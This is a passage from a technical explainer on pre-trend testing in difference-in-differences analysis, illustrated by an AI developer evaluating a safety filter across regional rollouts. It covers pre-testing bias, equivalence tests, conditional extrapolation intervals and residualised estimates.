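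De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille read these results as showing that pre-testing is "rarely very harmful". They note that selection increased the bias by more than 20% in only two papers for the average effect and in nine for the first-period effect. But the original bias in the first period was usually small, and Roth's intervals for that effect missed the true value at most 21% of the time after a passed test. In most of these papers, the undetected trend was a bigger problem than the selection. An evaluator who knows only that a launch passed the test cannot tell whether it resembles the typical paper or one of the extremes.

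### Searching for a flat plot

Selection can occur without a formal test or a decision to abandon the study. *Integrating Diagnostic Checks into Estimation* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2026) describes how researchers respond to a pre-trend by changing the control variables, the event window or the weights. Each change may be reasonable in itself, but if researchers stop when the plot looks flat, noise partly determines which version is published.

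Suppose an evaluator of the useless filter can choose between four comparison groups. The first-wave regions are drifting by 1.96 a month relative to each group, and for simplicity the noise is independent across the four comparisons. Each comparison has a 50% chance of passing, so there is a 94% chance that at least one does. If the evaluator tries them in turn and reports the first that passes, the average reported estimate is still −2.36, but the evaluator is almost twice as likely to report one than with only one group. In practice, the comparisons would share the noise in the first-wave regions, so the chance that at least one passes would be lower than 94%.

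Choosing the flattest plot, which looks the most convincing, distorts the estimate more than accepting the first plot that passes. With many comparison groups, the flattest one will have a pre-launch coefficient close to zero. The formula then gives an average estimate of −1.96 + 0.5 × (0 − 1.96), or −2.94, and a 95% interval that misses the true effect 87% of the time.

Shortening the window has a similar effect. With two pre-launch coefficients and a drift of 0.93 a month, half of launches pass. If the evaluator drops month −2 after a failure, perhaps because it seems too old to be relevant, 85% of launches pass. Among these, the average estimate for the first month is −1.07, compared with −0.93 without selection. Dropping old months can be justified, for instance when they come from a retired model, but the reason can't depend on the coefficients.

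Dropping regions changes which effect is being estimated, as well as the noise in the estimate. If an evaluator removes the first-wave regions with the steepest pre-trends, the estimate describes the effect only in the remaining regions. Some of the removed regions may have had no real drift, just an unusual reference month. Sarfati and Vilfort show that the distortion arises whenever the reported estimate is correlated with the check used to select it.

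This distortion can occur even if nobody looks at the estimated effects. Some proposals for reducing publication bias would have referees judge a study's design before they see its results. Roth points out that published estimates could still be distorted if those referees see the pre-launch coefficients. An internal review that approves an evaluation based on its pre-launch plot would introduce the same kind of selection. If evaluators reported how many versions they tried, with the pre-launch and post-launch estimates from each, reviewers could at least see how much selection was possible.

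## Deciding whether screening on the test does more good than harm

Discarding launches that fail a pre-trend test has two opposing effects. Among launches with a differential trend, those that pass usually give worse estimates than those that fail. But launches with a differential trend fail more often than those without one, so they make up a smaller share of the launches that remain. Econometricians disagree about which effect is usually larger.

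### Average bias in a pool of launches

Abadie and colleagues compare the two effects using Bayes' rule. Imagine a pool of launches in which a share θ have the same differential trend and the rest have parallel trends. Let B be the average bias in all the drifting launches, and B_pass the average bias in the drifting launches that pass. The test has power π against the drift and size α. Sound launches have no bias on average, whether or not the evaluator screens them, so the average bias is

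All launches: θB

Launches that pass: B_pass × θ(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)(1 − α)]

The fraction in the second line is the share of passing launches that are drifting.

Suppose a developer launches the useless filter 200 times, and reports are drifting by 1.96 a month in 100 of them. The test has a power of 50% and a size of 5%, so 50 drifting launches and 95 sound ones pass. Estimates from the drifting launches that pass overstate the filter's effect by 2.36 reports on average. Across all 145 passing launches, the average bias is 50 × 2.36/145, or 0.81 reports. Screening therefore reduces the average bias by 17%, from 0.98 reports.

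Now suppose that 180 of the 200 launches are drifting. Then 90 drifting launches and 19 sound ones pass, and their average bias is 1.95 reports. Without screening, the average bias would be 1.76, so screening increases it by 10%.

The share of drifting launches at which screening makes no difference is

θ* = [(1 − α) − r(1 − π)] / (π − α), where r = B_pass/B

In the filter example, r is 2.36/1.96, or 1.204, which gives a break-even share of about 77%.

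Screening lowers the average bias if the launches it discards are more biased than the pool as a whole, and raises it if they are less biased. Drifting launches that fail the test have an average bias of 1.56 reports. That is well above the pool's average of 0.98 when half the launches are drifting, but below its average of 1.76 when nine in ten are.

The next table shows how screening changes the average bias in the first month after launch for other drifts, with one pre-launch coefficient.

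| Drift per month | Power | 10% of launches drifting | 50% drifting | 90% drifting | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | +10% | +11% | +12% | None |
| 1 | 17% | +2% | +7% | +13% | None |
| 1.96 | 50% | −34% | −17% | +10% | 77% |
| 2.8 | 80% | −71% | −56% | −9% | 93% |

If the drift is one report a month or less, screening increases the average bias no matter how few launches are drifting. A launch with a drift of one report a month usually fails the test only when noise raises its pre-launch coefficient by about one more report, and the same noise usually makes the filter look less effective. The drifting launches that fail therefore have an average bias of only 0.27 reports, so discarding them removes some of the best estimates in the pool.

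Screening does better when the evaluator estimates an average over six months. The original bias is then much larger, while passing the test adds the same amount of bias as before. The break-even share rises to 94% for a drift of 1.96 and to 71% for a drift of one.

An evaluator may care more about how often a useless filter appears to have a significant effect. If half the launches have a drift of 1.96, screening lowers this rate only slightly, from 27.5% to about 26%. If nine in ten do, screening raises it from about 46% to 56%. The break-even share is about 61%, above which screening makes these false findings more common.

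### The disagreement between Roth and Abadie and colleagues

Roth makes the same comparison for a journal that publishes only studies without a significant pre-trend. The average bias of published studies under this rule, divided by the average bias without it, is the product of two ratios. The first is the share of flawed studies among those published divided by their share among all studies, and it is usually below 1. The second is the average bias of flawed studies that pass divided by the average bias of all flawed studies, and it is often above 1. Roth concludes that the rule could raise or lower the average bias in published work. The rule is least effective when nearly all studies are flawed, or when flawed studies are almost as likely to pass as sound ones.

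Abadie and colleagues accept this reasoning but expect the benefits of screening to outweigh the risks. Their evidence is the divorce-law simulation described earlier. In the flawed studies, the divorce rate in the reforming states drifted upwards by 0.035 per 1,000 people a year. Screening on the clustered sup-t test reduced the average bias of the regression estimates.

The result depends on the assumption that half the studies are flawed, meaning that their trends diverge. The test rejected 50% of the flawed studies and 14.6% of the sound ones, so 37% of the studies that passed were flawed. Screening therefore reduces the average bias unless the flawed studies that pass have an average bias more than 35% larger than that of all flawed studies. If nine in ten studies had been flawed, screening would have helped only if that difference were less than 7%.

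In Roth's survey, passing the pre-trend test increased the bias of flawed studies by a median of 51% for the first period after treatment and about 12% for the average over all periods. With a power of 50% and a size of 5%, these figures give break-even shares of flawed studies of 43% and 87%. The case for screening is therefore much stronger for long-run averages than for first-month effects. Testing several coefficients separately rejects more sound studies, which lowers both shares.

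The choice of test involves a similar trade-off. In the divorce simulation, screening with separate clustered tests would discard 43% of the sound studies, but only 29% of the studies that passed would have diverging trends. The wild bootstrap would discard only 5% of the sound studies, but 42% of the studies that passed would have diverging trends. A developer that runs six evaluations a year may have too few to use the stricter screen.

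Abadie and colleagues also screened estimates from the imputation method of Borusyak and colleagues. Screening reduced the bias of these estimates more than that of the regression estimates, but they mostly remained more biased, especially soon after the reform. The imputation method compares outcomes after launch with the average of all the months before it, whereas the regression compares them with only the last month before launch, the reference month. With a steady drift and 12 months of data before launch, the pre-launch months are on average 5.5 months before the reference month, so the bias in month 1 is 6.5 months of drift instead of one.

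For the real divorce data, Abadie and colleagues compared the confidence band around the pre-reform coefficients with the estimated effects. Many of the effects, particularly in the first years after a reform, fell outside the band, so the test could have detected a pre-reform gap as large as those effects. This check is useful, but a smaller gap before launch can still grow into a large bias if the drift continues for years.

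### Confidence intervals after a passed test

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille defend pre-testing on different grounds. They prove that if the tested conditions hold, a 95% interval still contains the true effect at least 95% of the time among datasets that pass. They also show that this remains true if a study has to pass several tests at once, as long as each is symmetric and convex in the sense explained in the previous section. It also holds for one-sided intervals, which a developer might use to show that a filter prevents at least a certain number of reports.

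The theorem weakens one argument for the imputation method. Under strict assumptions about the noise, the method's intervals have exactly the right coverage after a pass, which Borusyak and colleagues consider an advantage. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille reply that, under parallel trends, intervals from the other estimators that allow effects to differ between waves are also valid after a pass, though they may be wider than necessary.

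This guarantee does not help when a launch is drifting, and a pass does not rule out drift. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) warns that tests run after a passed specification check can reject a true null hypothesis far too often, even in very large samples. This happens in the filter example, where the drift is about two standard errors. Half the launches pass, and about two-thirds of the intervals for those launches miss the true effect.

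The theorem also assumes that the tested condition holds exactly. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) points out that the theorem does not immediately extend to the weaker condition that any violation before launch is acceptably small. Most evaluators of a rollout would claim only this weaker condition.

It also does not cover an evaluator who chooses between comparison groups. In an example from *Valid Tests and Confidence Intervals in Difference-in-Differences* (2026), every candidate group satisfies parallel trends and the interval already corrects for the pre-trend test, but its coverage after the evaluator has chosen a group is 90.8% instead of 95%.

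### Drifts in both directions

The calculations so far assume that all drifting launches drift in the same direction. If some drift upwards and others downwards, screening is more likely to help.

The April 2026 revision by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille shows that coverage can rise after a pass even when the tested conditions fail. The inequality behind their original theorem implies that this can also happen in a pool of launches. Suppose the drift varies across launches and is normally distributed around zero. The errors in the pre-launch and post-launch coefficients are then jointly normal with mean zero across the whole pool, as they are for a single launch with parallel trends. By the same inequality, coverage among the launches that pass is at least as high as coverage among all launches.

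For example, if the drift has a standard deviation of 1.96 reports a month and the other figures are the same as in the filter example, the 95% interval misses the true effect in 37% of all launches and in about 27% of those that pass. Screening helps because it mostly removes the launches with the largest drifts. The remaining intervals still miss the true effect more than five times as often as they should.

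*Inference in Difference-in-Differences* finds something similar for shocks that hit neighbouring regions at the same time. Standard errors clustered by region ignore such shocks. Passing a pre-test should not make false positives more common in that setting, but when there are few periods before treatment, analyses affected by these shocks can often pass the test and still produce many false positives.

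An evaluator should expect drifts in one direction or both, depending on how the developer orders its rollouts. A developer that always starts with its fastest-improving teams will tend to overstate the benefit of every tool it evaluates. The drifts may cancel if one product manager starts with improving teams and another with struggling ones. The records described earlier therefore matter for the whole set of evaluations as well as for each launch.

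### Why false positives fell in one simulation

In Ghose Chowdhury's simulation, the false positive rate was 71.7% across all datasets and 24.9% among those that passed the pre-trend test, which appears to favour screening. But any fall is surprising if screening makes a drifting study worse.

The likely explanation is that the figures combine datasets of different sizes. The simulations cover several sample sizes, and the test's power rises with the number of units, but Ghose Chowdhury gives no sample size for either rate.

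This could happen in a version of the filter example. Suppose every launch has a drift of one report a month. Half the evaluations are small, with a standard error of 1, and half are large, with a standard error of 0.25.

| | Evaluations that pass | Significant estimates, all | Significant estimates, those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 83% | 17% | 20% |
| Large | 2% | 98% | Almost 100% |
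| Both together | 43% | 57% | 22% |

In both rows, the false positive rate is higher among evaluations that pass the test, yet in the combined figures it falls from 57% to 22%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group reverses when the groups are combined. The reversal occurs because almost all the large evaluations fail the test, so 98% of those that pass are small, and small evaluations rarely find anything significant. The average bias still rises, from 1 report to about 1.15.

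The form of the regression is another reason to suspect that sample size explains most of the fall. Ghose Chowdhury's main regression has a single treatment indicator, so with one launch date it compares the average after launch with the average before it. If the noise is independent across periods and equally large in each, the average before launch is unrelated to the differences between pre-launch periods that the test examines. If the false-positive rates come from that regression, passing the test should then leave the rate unchanged at any given sample size. Noise that carries over between periods could produce some genuine reduction, but probably not one this large.

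Screening in such a pool therefore favours imprecise studies. They produce fewer false claims because they produce fewer claims overall, and they would also miss most real effects.

### A developer that screens its own evaluations

A developer that evaluates many of its own rollouts has a pool like the ones above, and it decides which results to release. Suppose it evaluates 100 filters that do nothing, half of them in launches with a drift of 1.96. If it announced every statistically significant reduction, it would make about 26 false claims. If it also required a passed pre-trend test, it would make about 18. The test is worthwhile here because it prevents roughly a third of the false claims.

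But passing the test does little to make any one of those claims more credible. Screening on the test only reduces the share of false claims that come from drifting launches from about 95% to about 94%. Customers and regulators who see only the announcements also cannot tell how many evaluations the developer withheld.

Requiring a pass also gives the developer a reason to run weak tests. A small evaluation with one pre-launch coefficient is much more likely to pass than a large one with a year of pre-launch data. An outside reader should ask for the test's power before relying on a pass, particularly if the developer chose the sample size and the number of pre-launch months.

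Whether screening does more good than harm also depends on what the developer does after a failed test. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille note that a rejection can reduce bias if it leads the analyst to use a less biased estimator. Abadie and colleagues mention allowing each region its own linear trend, or using a synthetic control, a weighted combination of untreated regions that tracks the treated region before launch. If the developer drops the evaluation, its staff will still have to decide whether to extend the filter to more regions, but with less information. If it tries several estimators and releases the most favourable result, it introduces a new form of selection.

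Ghose Chowdhury recommends reporting the estimate whether or not the evaluation passes the test, along with an analysis of how sensitive the estimate is to violations of parallel trends. A developer that keeps the pass requirement should at least publish how many evaluations it ran and how many passed, so that readers can estimate the share that were drifting. If 29 of 40 evaluations passed, and the test had a size of 5% and a power of 50%, the estimated share would be (0.95 − 0.725)/0.45, or 50%. With only 40 evaluations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 81%, so readers could not be sure that the share was below the break-even value of 77%.

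## Tests and estimates designed to be used together

After a pre-trend test passes, evaluators usually report the estimate and interval they would have reported without one. Econometricians have proposed changes to the test, the interval and the estimate.

### Requiring evidence that the drift is small

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that a new drug works about as well as an old one, because a trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. They therefore choose a margin, the largest difference they can tolerate, and require the data to rule out anything larger. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, or a non-inferiority test if it rules out differences in one direction only.

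Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), in *Nothing to See Here?*, apply the idea to pre-trends. For the version published in 2026, they reviewed all 51 difference-in-differences papers from 2018 to 2022 in the medical journals *JAMA* and *JAMA Internal Medicine*. In 27, the researchers plotted the groups and judged that they looked parallel. In 18, they tested for a difference in slope and took a p-value above 0.05 to mean there was none.

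With one pre-launch coefficient b₋₁, an equivalence test at the 5% level has three steps:

1. Choose a margin m before looking at the pre-launch coefficients.
2. Estimate b₋₁ and its standard error s.
3. Pass the launch if |b₋₁| + 1.645s is less than m. This happens when the whole 90% confidence interval for the coefficient lies between −m and m.

If the true coefficient is as large as m, the launch passes at most 5% of the time. Unlike an ordinary test, this test therefore limits how often the evaluator accepts a launch with a large drift.

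In the filter example, the launches that pass the ordinary test have an average pre-launch coefficient of 1.16, with a standard error of 1. A launch with that coefficient would pass an equivalence test only if the margin were above about 2.8 reports. That margin is larger in size than the average estimated effect in those launches, −2.36, so the evaluator would have to treat some drifts larger than the effect as negligible. Even a pre-launch coefficient of zero would need a margin above 1.64.

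More data make the equivalence test easier to pass when trends are parallel. The table compares the two tests for a margin of one report.

| Standard error | No drift: passes ordinary test | No drift: passes equivalence test | Drift of 1: passes ordinary test | Drift of 1: passes equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Never | 83% | Never |
| 0.5 | 95% | 28% | 48% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 98% | 2% | 5% |

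An equivalence test therefore removes the incentive to run small evaluations. It also allows trivial drifts, which an ordinary test would flag in a large enough dataset.

*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (Dette and Schumann, 2023) uses a slightly more lenient cut-off, taken from the distribution of the absolute value of a normal variable. When there is no drift, this cut-off raises the pass rate from zero to 8% in the first row and from 28% to 33% in the second. A drift equal to the margin still passes only 5% of the time.

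With several pre-launch coefficients, the simplest rule requires each to pass its own equivalence test. This rule needs no correction for the number of tests, because one large violation is enough to make a pass unlikely. But it rejects many launches where parallel trends hold. With a margin of 2.8, a standard error of 1 and correlations of 0.5, their pass rate falls from 75% with one coefficient to 48% with three. Dette and Schumann found in simulations that a version based on the wild bootstrap was more powerful with several coefficients. All their tests became harder to pass with more pre-treatment periods.

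### Choosing the margin

A margin has to apply to some summary of the pre-launch coefficients. Dette and Schumann offer three: the largest absolute coefficient, the absolute value of the average, and the root mean square. If the coefficients are +2 and −2, the average is zero, while the other two are 2. The average gives the most powerful test but is suitable only if the evaluator is confident that all the violations have the same sign.

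None of these summaries directly gives the bias in the estimated effect, so Bilinski and Hatfield set the margin on the scale of the effect. They estimate the effect twice, once assuming parallel trends and once allowing the treated group its own linear trend. The difference between the two estimates is the slope of the differential trend multiplied by T/2, where T is the number of periods before and after launch combined. An evaluator with 12 months of data before launch and six after would multiply the slope by nine, so a drift of 0.1 reports a month would change the average effect by 0.9.

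The filter example has three months of data, so the multiplier is 1.5. A pre-launch coefficient of 1.16 implies a slope of −1.16 and a difference of −1.74 between the two estimates. With a standard error of 1.5, that difference passes only if the margin is above about 4.2. With 12 months before launch and one after, and the same monthly noise, the standard error would fall to about 0.38. A flat estimated slope would then pass with any margin above 0.63. The longer record helps this much only because the calculation assumes any drift is linear.

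Bilinski and Hatfield suggest tying the margin to an effect that the study has good power to detect. For example, a developer might extend a filter only if it prevents at least two reports per 10,000 conversations. The margin should then be well below two, because otherwise a launch could pass the test even if drift alone accounted for the whole benefit.

The evaluator also has to choose the margin before seeing the data. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) quotes a warning from biostatisticians that a test may not be interpretable if the margin can change depending on the observations. An evaluator who first calculates that a launch passes only with a margin of at least 2.8, and then decides that 3 is acceptable, can pass any launch this way.

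When the margin can't be set convincingly in advance, Dette and Schumann recommend reporting the smallest margin at which the data would pass and comparing it with the estimated effect. They applied this to a well-known study of police and crime in Buenos Aires. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish institution in 1994, 37 of the 876 city blocks in the data received extra police protection. The original study found no significant pre-trend and estimated that protection prevented between 0.058 and 0.081 car thefts per block per month. The smallest margins that passed ranged from 0.086 to 0.156, depending on the test and the months included.

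Every one of those margins exceeded the largest estimated effect, so Dette and Schumann doubt that there was any effect. Their test can't support a conclusion that strong, since with only 37 protected blocks, noise alone could make the margins large. The data from the pre-attack months can't rule out a drift as large as the estimated effect, but they don't show that there was one.

### A pass still selects

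Equivalence tests do not remove pre-testing bias. In the filter example, suppose the margin is 2.8, so that a launch passes if its pre-launch coefficient is within about 1.16 of zero. With the drift of 1.96, 21% of launches pass, compared with 50% under the ordinary test. This stronger selection increases the bias. The launches that pass have an average pre-launch coefficient of 0.60 and an average estimated effect of −2.64, which is further from the true effect than the average of −2.36 after an ordinary pass. The usual 95% interval misses the true effect in 78% of them, compared with 67% after an ordinary pass.

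The equivalence test can still lower the average bias across all the launches that pass. In the earlier pool of 200 launches, half of them drifting by 1.96, about 21 drifting launches and 75 sound ones pass. Their average bias is 0.58 reports, compared with 0.81 after the ordinary test, but the developer loses 20 more sound evaluations. An ordinary test with a narrower band would give the same results here, because for a given standard error the two tests differ only in their cut-off.

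A non-inferiority test can create bias even when trends are parallel. Suppose the evaluator worries only about drift that would make the filter look better than it is, and so rejects only large positive pre-launch coefficients. With the same margin, a filter with no effect would then appear to prevent 0.12 reports on average.

Roth and colleagues consider equivalence tests an improvement on the standard test, but note that using them doesn't guarantee anything about the confidence interval for the effect. An evaluator who wants that guarantee also has to change how the interval is calculated.

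### An interval that allows for the earlier drift

In *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, Mikhaeil and Harshaw design a test and an estimate to be used together. They assume that if the drift was acceptably small before launch, it does not get worse afterward. They then widen the interval to account for the drift, rather than trying to show that it is negligible.

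They measure violations by how much the differential trend changes from one month to the next:

Rₜ = δₜ − δₜ₋₁

The severity of the violations in a period is a summary of the absolute values of Rₜ, such as their average or their maximum. If S_pre is the severity before launch, S_post the severity after it, and M a threshold chosen in advance, the conditional extrapolation assumption is:

If S_pre ≤ M, then S_post ≤ S_pre.

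If S_pre is above M, the assumption places no limit on what happens after launch. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose M and the summary of severity.
2. Estimate the month-to-month violations before launch, and calculate their severity.
3. If the estimated severity is M or more, stop and report no effect estimate.
4. Otherwise, report the usual estimate with the interval

estimate ± (κ × estimated S_pre + c)

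The number κ converts monthly severity into the largest bias that severity could cause, and c allows for noise in the estimates of both the effect and the severity. To find c, the evaluator simulates many sets of errors from the estimated covariance matrix. For each set, the evaluator adds the absolute error in the effect to κ times the severity calculated from the errors in the monthly violations. The evaluator then sets c to the 95th percentile of these sums.

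The filter example has one month on each side of the reference month, so κ is 1 and c is about 3.40. For a launch with a pre-launch coefficient of 1.16 and an estimate of −2.36, the interval runs from −6.9 to 2.2. The usual interval runs from −4.3 to −0.4 and wrongly excludes zero.

For an average over six months, κ depends on how the evaluator summarises severity. If severity is the maximum monthly drift before launch, drift in any month after launch can't exceed that maximum. The bias is at most 3.5 times the severity, the same multiple that a steady drift produces. If severity is the average monthly drift before launch, six months' worth of drift could all occur in the first month after launch and remain, so κ is 6. Using the average makes severity less sensitive to one unusual month before launch, but allows a larger bias after launch.

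Mikhaeil and Harshaw prove that, in large samples, at least 95% of the intervals they report contain the true effect. Besides the extrapolation assumption, the proof requires that the true severity before launch is not too close to the threshold. They consider this requirement the method's biggest drawback, because near the threshold noise determines whether a launch passes. In their simulations, when severity was below the threshold, their intervals had the right coverage after a pass, while conventional intervals did not. When severity was above the threshold and violations grew tenfold after launch, neither kind of interval was reliable.

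Mikhaeil and Harshaw's main illustration comes from Vietnam, where the government abolished an elected tier of local government, the District People's Councils, in ten provinces in 2009. Officials chose the provinces to represent different regions and levels of development, which makes parallel trends more plausible. Surveys from 2006 and 2008 provide one measure of the violation of parallel trends before the change, and a 2010 survey measures the outcomes after it. Mikhaeil and Harshaw set the threshold at half the average level of each outcome.

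Two of the three outcomes passed the test. The estimated violation was close to zero but imprecise for educational and cultural programmes, and larger but more precise for the use of tap water. The intervals for both outcomes were wider than the conventional ones and included zero. The third outcome, whether a commune had an agricultural extension centre, failed because its trends before the reform differed too much, so the paper reports no effect estimate for it.

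A threshold of half the outcome's level is loose, since it would allow a drift of 20 reports a month in first-wave regions with 40 reports. The interval would then extend at least 20 reports on each side, so a false claim is unlikely as long as the drift gets no worse. However, a loose threshold risks extending the assumption to groups that may have little in common.

The result can also depend on how severity is defined. Mikhaeil and Harshaw compared crime in Virginia, which passed a law on carrying guns in 1989, with crime in Maryland, using real state averages with simulated county-level noise added. Assault rates passed when severity was the average change from year to year, but failed when it was the largest gap relative to the reference year, with a different threshold. The yearly changes were moderate but mostly in the same direction. The two measures also imply different assumptions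 about the future. If the groups drift apart steadily, the assumption about monthly changes holds exactly, but the one about gaps fails once there are more months after launch than before it.

### An assumption that no data can confirm

Mikhaeil and Harshaw acknowledge that their assumption is no easier to verify than parallel trends, because both concern what would have happened without the treatment. If the first-wave regions receive a model update on launch day, the violation is zero before launch but may be large afterward, and no choice of threshold helps. If the update removes three reports, the interval in the filter example wrongly excludes zero in about 14% of launches. With a hundred times more data, it would do so almost every time.

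The defence of this assumption is that researchers who run a pre-trend test already rely on something like it. An evaluator usually has a reason to expect similar trends, such as neighbouring regions responding to the same news. A large violation before launch suggests that the reason is wrong, which leaves no basis for any claim about the months after launch. If the violation is small, the evaluator can still rely on that reason. Rival methods bound the later drift whatever the test result, so they don't need a test.

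This defence justifies having a threshold, but not such a sharp one. With M set at two reports, an evaluator could bound the later bias if they knew the monthly drift was 1.9, but not if they knew it was 2.1. Few explanations for similar trends fail so abruptly. Mikhaeil and Harshaw therefore provide a version in which the later severity can be a chosen multiple of the earlier one, so readers can see at what multiple the result loses significance.

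The method covers only launches in which all treated units start at the same time. In a rollout with several waves, an evaluator could apply it to one wave at a time, using regions still waiting for deployment as the comparison group. Mikhaeil and Harshaw leave the extension to staggered launches for future work because it would need a different assumption.

### Subtracting what the pre-launch coefficients predict

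Sarfati and Vilfort change the estimate instead. They remove the part of it that is correlated with the pre-launch coefficients, so that a pass no longer shifts it. They call this residualisation. It requires the following steps:

1. Estimate the effect, the pre-launch coefficients, and the covariance matrix of all of them.
2. Use that matrix to calculate λ, the weights from the formula for pre-testing bias.
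3. Multiply each pre-launch coefficient by its weight, and subtract the results from the estimated effect.
4. Calculate the new standard error from the variance that remains.

In the filter example, λ is 0.5, so the residualised estimate is b₁ − 0.5b₋₁. Its variance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which gives a standard error of 0.87. Under parallel trends, this reduces the variance as much as a third more data would, and the estimate is still unbiased because b₋₁ is zero on average.

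The new estimate has a simple interpretation. Let gₜ be the measured gap between the first-wave and other regions in month t. Then b₁ is g₁ − g₀ and b₋₁ is g₋₁ − g₀, so

b₁ − 0.5b₋₁ = g₁ − (g₋₁ + g₀)/2

Residualisation changes the baseline from the reference month to the average of both pre-launch months. With K pre-launch coefficients and the same pattern of noise, the baseline becomes the average of all K + 1 pre-launch months.

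For a single launch date, the imputation method of Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess produces this same estimate. The method is the most precise available when the noise has constant variance and is unrelated from month to month, which is why its estimate is independent of the test. If the estimate were correlated with coefficients that are zero under parallel trends, an evaluator could make it more precise by subtracting the correlated part. Bilinski and Hatfield also measure effects relative to the average of the pre-launch months, and they show that under similar conditions, screening with their equivalence test adds no bias.

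The two methods differ when noise persists. Suppose 40% of each month's noise carries over into the next, and the coefficients still have standard errors of 1. The correlation between the pre-launch and post-launch coefficients is then 0.3, so residualisation subtracts only 0.3 times the pre-launch coefficient, and its baseline gives 70% of the weight to month 0. The imputation method still weights the two baseline months equally, so its estimate is correlated with the test, and passing the test shifts the estimate by about 0.16 reports in the filter example.

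Sarfati and Vilfort call their method a "free lunch", partly because the evaluator does not need to know which test a researcher or reviewer used. The result holds for separate tests, joint tests and sup-t tests. But if the evaluator chose between several comparison groups, the subtraction would have to include the pre-launch coefficients from every group that influenced the choice. The weights come from an estimated covariance matrix, which may be unreliable with only a few regions.

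Their one application is a randomised experiment in India, in which 408 workers received part of their wages at different times. The checks tested for differences in the workers' characteristics at the start, not for pre-trends. Residualisation raised the estimated effect on output from 0.109 to 0.122 standard deviations and reduced its standard error from 0.0465 to 0.0445, which is equivalent to having about 10% more data. Because treatment was randomised, the example doesn't show how the method performs when groups are drifting apart.

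### The bias that remains under a steady drift

In the filter example, the residualised estimate has an average of

−1.96 − 0.5 × 1.96 = −2.94

The average residualised estimate is the same whether or not a launch passes the test. Launches that pass have an average estimate of −2.36 and an average pre-launch coefficient of 1.16, and subtracting half the coefficient from the estimate gives −2.94. For launches that fail, the averages are −1.56 and 2.76, which also give −2.94. But the bias is now larger than it was in either group before residualisation. The usual estimate includes one month of drift, from month 0 to month 1, while the residualised estimate includes one and a half because its baseline lies halfway between months −1 and 0.

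The residualised estimate has a smaller standard error, which makes a wrong result more convincing. Its 95% interval misses the true effect in 92% of launches, whether or not they pass the test. The interval around the usual estimate misses it in 50% of all launches and 67% of those that pass.

Using more pre-launch months increases the bias further, as the earlier comparison of estimators in the divorce data illustrated. The relative increase is smaller for an average over several months after launch. With two pre-launch months, the bias in the six-month average grows from 3.5 months of drift to 4.

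### How this fits with the worst-case result

Sarfati and Vilfort also prove that residualisation gives the smallest worst-case bias among all estimates of the form b₁ − λb₋₁, or the equivalent with more coefficients. This seems to contradict the filter example, where subtracting half the pre-launch coefficient increases the bias by half.

The theorem compares estimates by the worst bias each could have under any small departure from the model up to a certain size, measured relative to the noise. The departure that causes the most bias may differ between estimates. In the filter example, every month is equally noisy, so the size of a violation can be measured by the sum of its squared deviations in the monthly gaps. The table shows three violations of the same size.

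| Violation | Gap in month −1 | Gap in month 0 | Gap in month 1 | Bias, usual estimate | Bias, residualised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | +1.96 | 0 | −1.96 | −1.96 | −2.94 |
| High reference month, then a low month | 0 | +1.96 | −1.96 | −3.92 | −2.94 |
| Fall at launch | +1.13 | +1.13 | −2.26 | −3.39 | −3.39 |

The usual estimate is most biased under the second violation, which disturbs the only month that the estimate uses as a baseline. The residualised estimate is most biased under the third. The residualised estimate's worst bias is 3.39, compared with 3.92 for the usual estimate, so the theorem holds. But a steady fall causes 87% of the residualised estimate's worst bias and only half of the usual estimate's.

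The worst-case comparison is therefore useful to an evaluator who has no idea how parallel trends might fail. Sarfati and Vilfort note that their result no longer applies if the evaluator can rule out some kinds of failure. The weight that minimises the variance then generally differs from the weight that minimises the worst-case bias, so the evaluator has to trade variance off against worst-case bias.

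If the only plausible failure is a steady drift of γ reports a month, the bias of b₁ − λb₋₁ is γ(1 + λ) in size. Residualisation sets λ at 0.5, which reduces the variance by 0.25 but raises the bias from γ to 1.5γ. Its mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) is smaller than the usual estimate's only if the drift is below about 0.45 reports a month.

Setting λ to −1 removes the bias from a steady drift. The estimate is then b₁ + b₋₁, which extends the pre-launch trend and measures the departure from it. Bilinski and Hatfield's second model estimates the same quantity when it allows the treated group its own linear trend. The standard error rises to 1.73. Selecting launches that pass still shifts the average estimate to −1.20 in the filter example, because launches pass when noise hides part of the trend that the estimate is meant to remove. The interval is still wide enough to contain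 the true effect in 95% of the launches that pass.

The next table compares the intervals in two situations. In the first, the filter does nothing and reports drift by 1.96 a month. In the second, trends are parallel and the filter prevents three reports. Mikhaeil and Harshaw's threshold is set at 1.96 so that their test uses the same band as the ordinary test.

| Interval | Useless filter with drift: misses the true effect after a pass | Filter that works, no drift: detects the effect, all launches |
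|---|---|---|
| Usual | 67% | 85% |
| Residualised | 92% | 93% |
| Linear trend removed | 5% | 41% |
| Mikhaeil and Harshaw | 3% | 14% |

The residualised interval detects a real effect most often, but when there is a drift, it also excludes the true effect most often. Mikhaeil and Harshaw's interval protects against the drift but would rarely detect an effect of three reports with so little data.

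A temporary surge changes the ranking. In the earlier example of a useless filter launched after a one-month spike, the usual estimate and the pre-launch coefficient both average −4. Residualisation halves the bias to −2 with one pre-launch coefficient and reduces it to −0.33 with 12 months of pre-launch data, since the spike affects only one of the 12 baseline months. Removing a linear trend doubles the bias to −8, because the evaluator mistakes the spike for the start of a steady rise. If the rise is permanent, the usual estimate is unbiased, but residualisation makes a useless filter appear to add two reports, or almost four with 12 months of data. The evaluator cannot tell the two cases apart from the pre-launch data, and so has to choose between these estimates using the incident logs and the developer's reasons for launching where it did.

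## Replacing the pass mark with bounds on the violation

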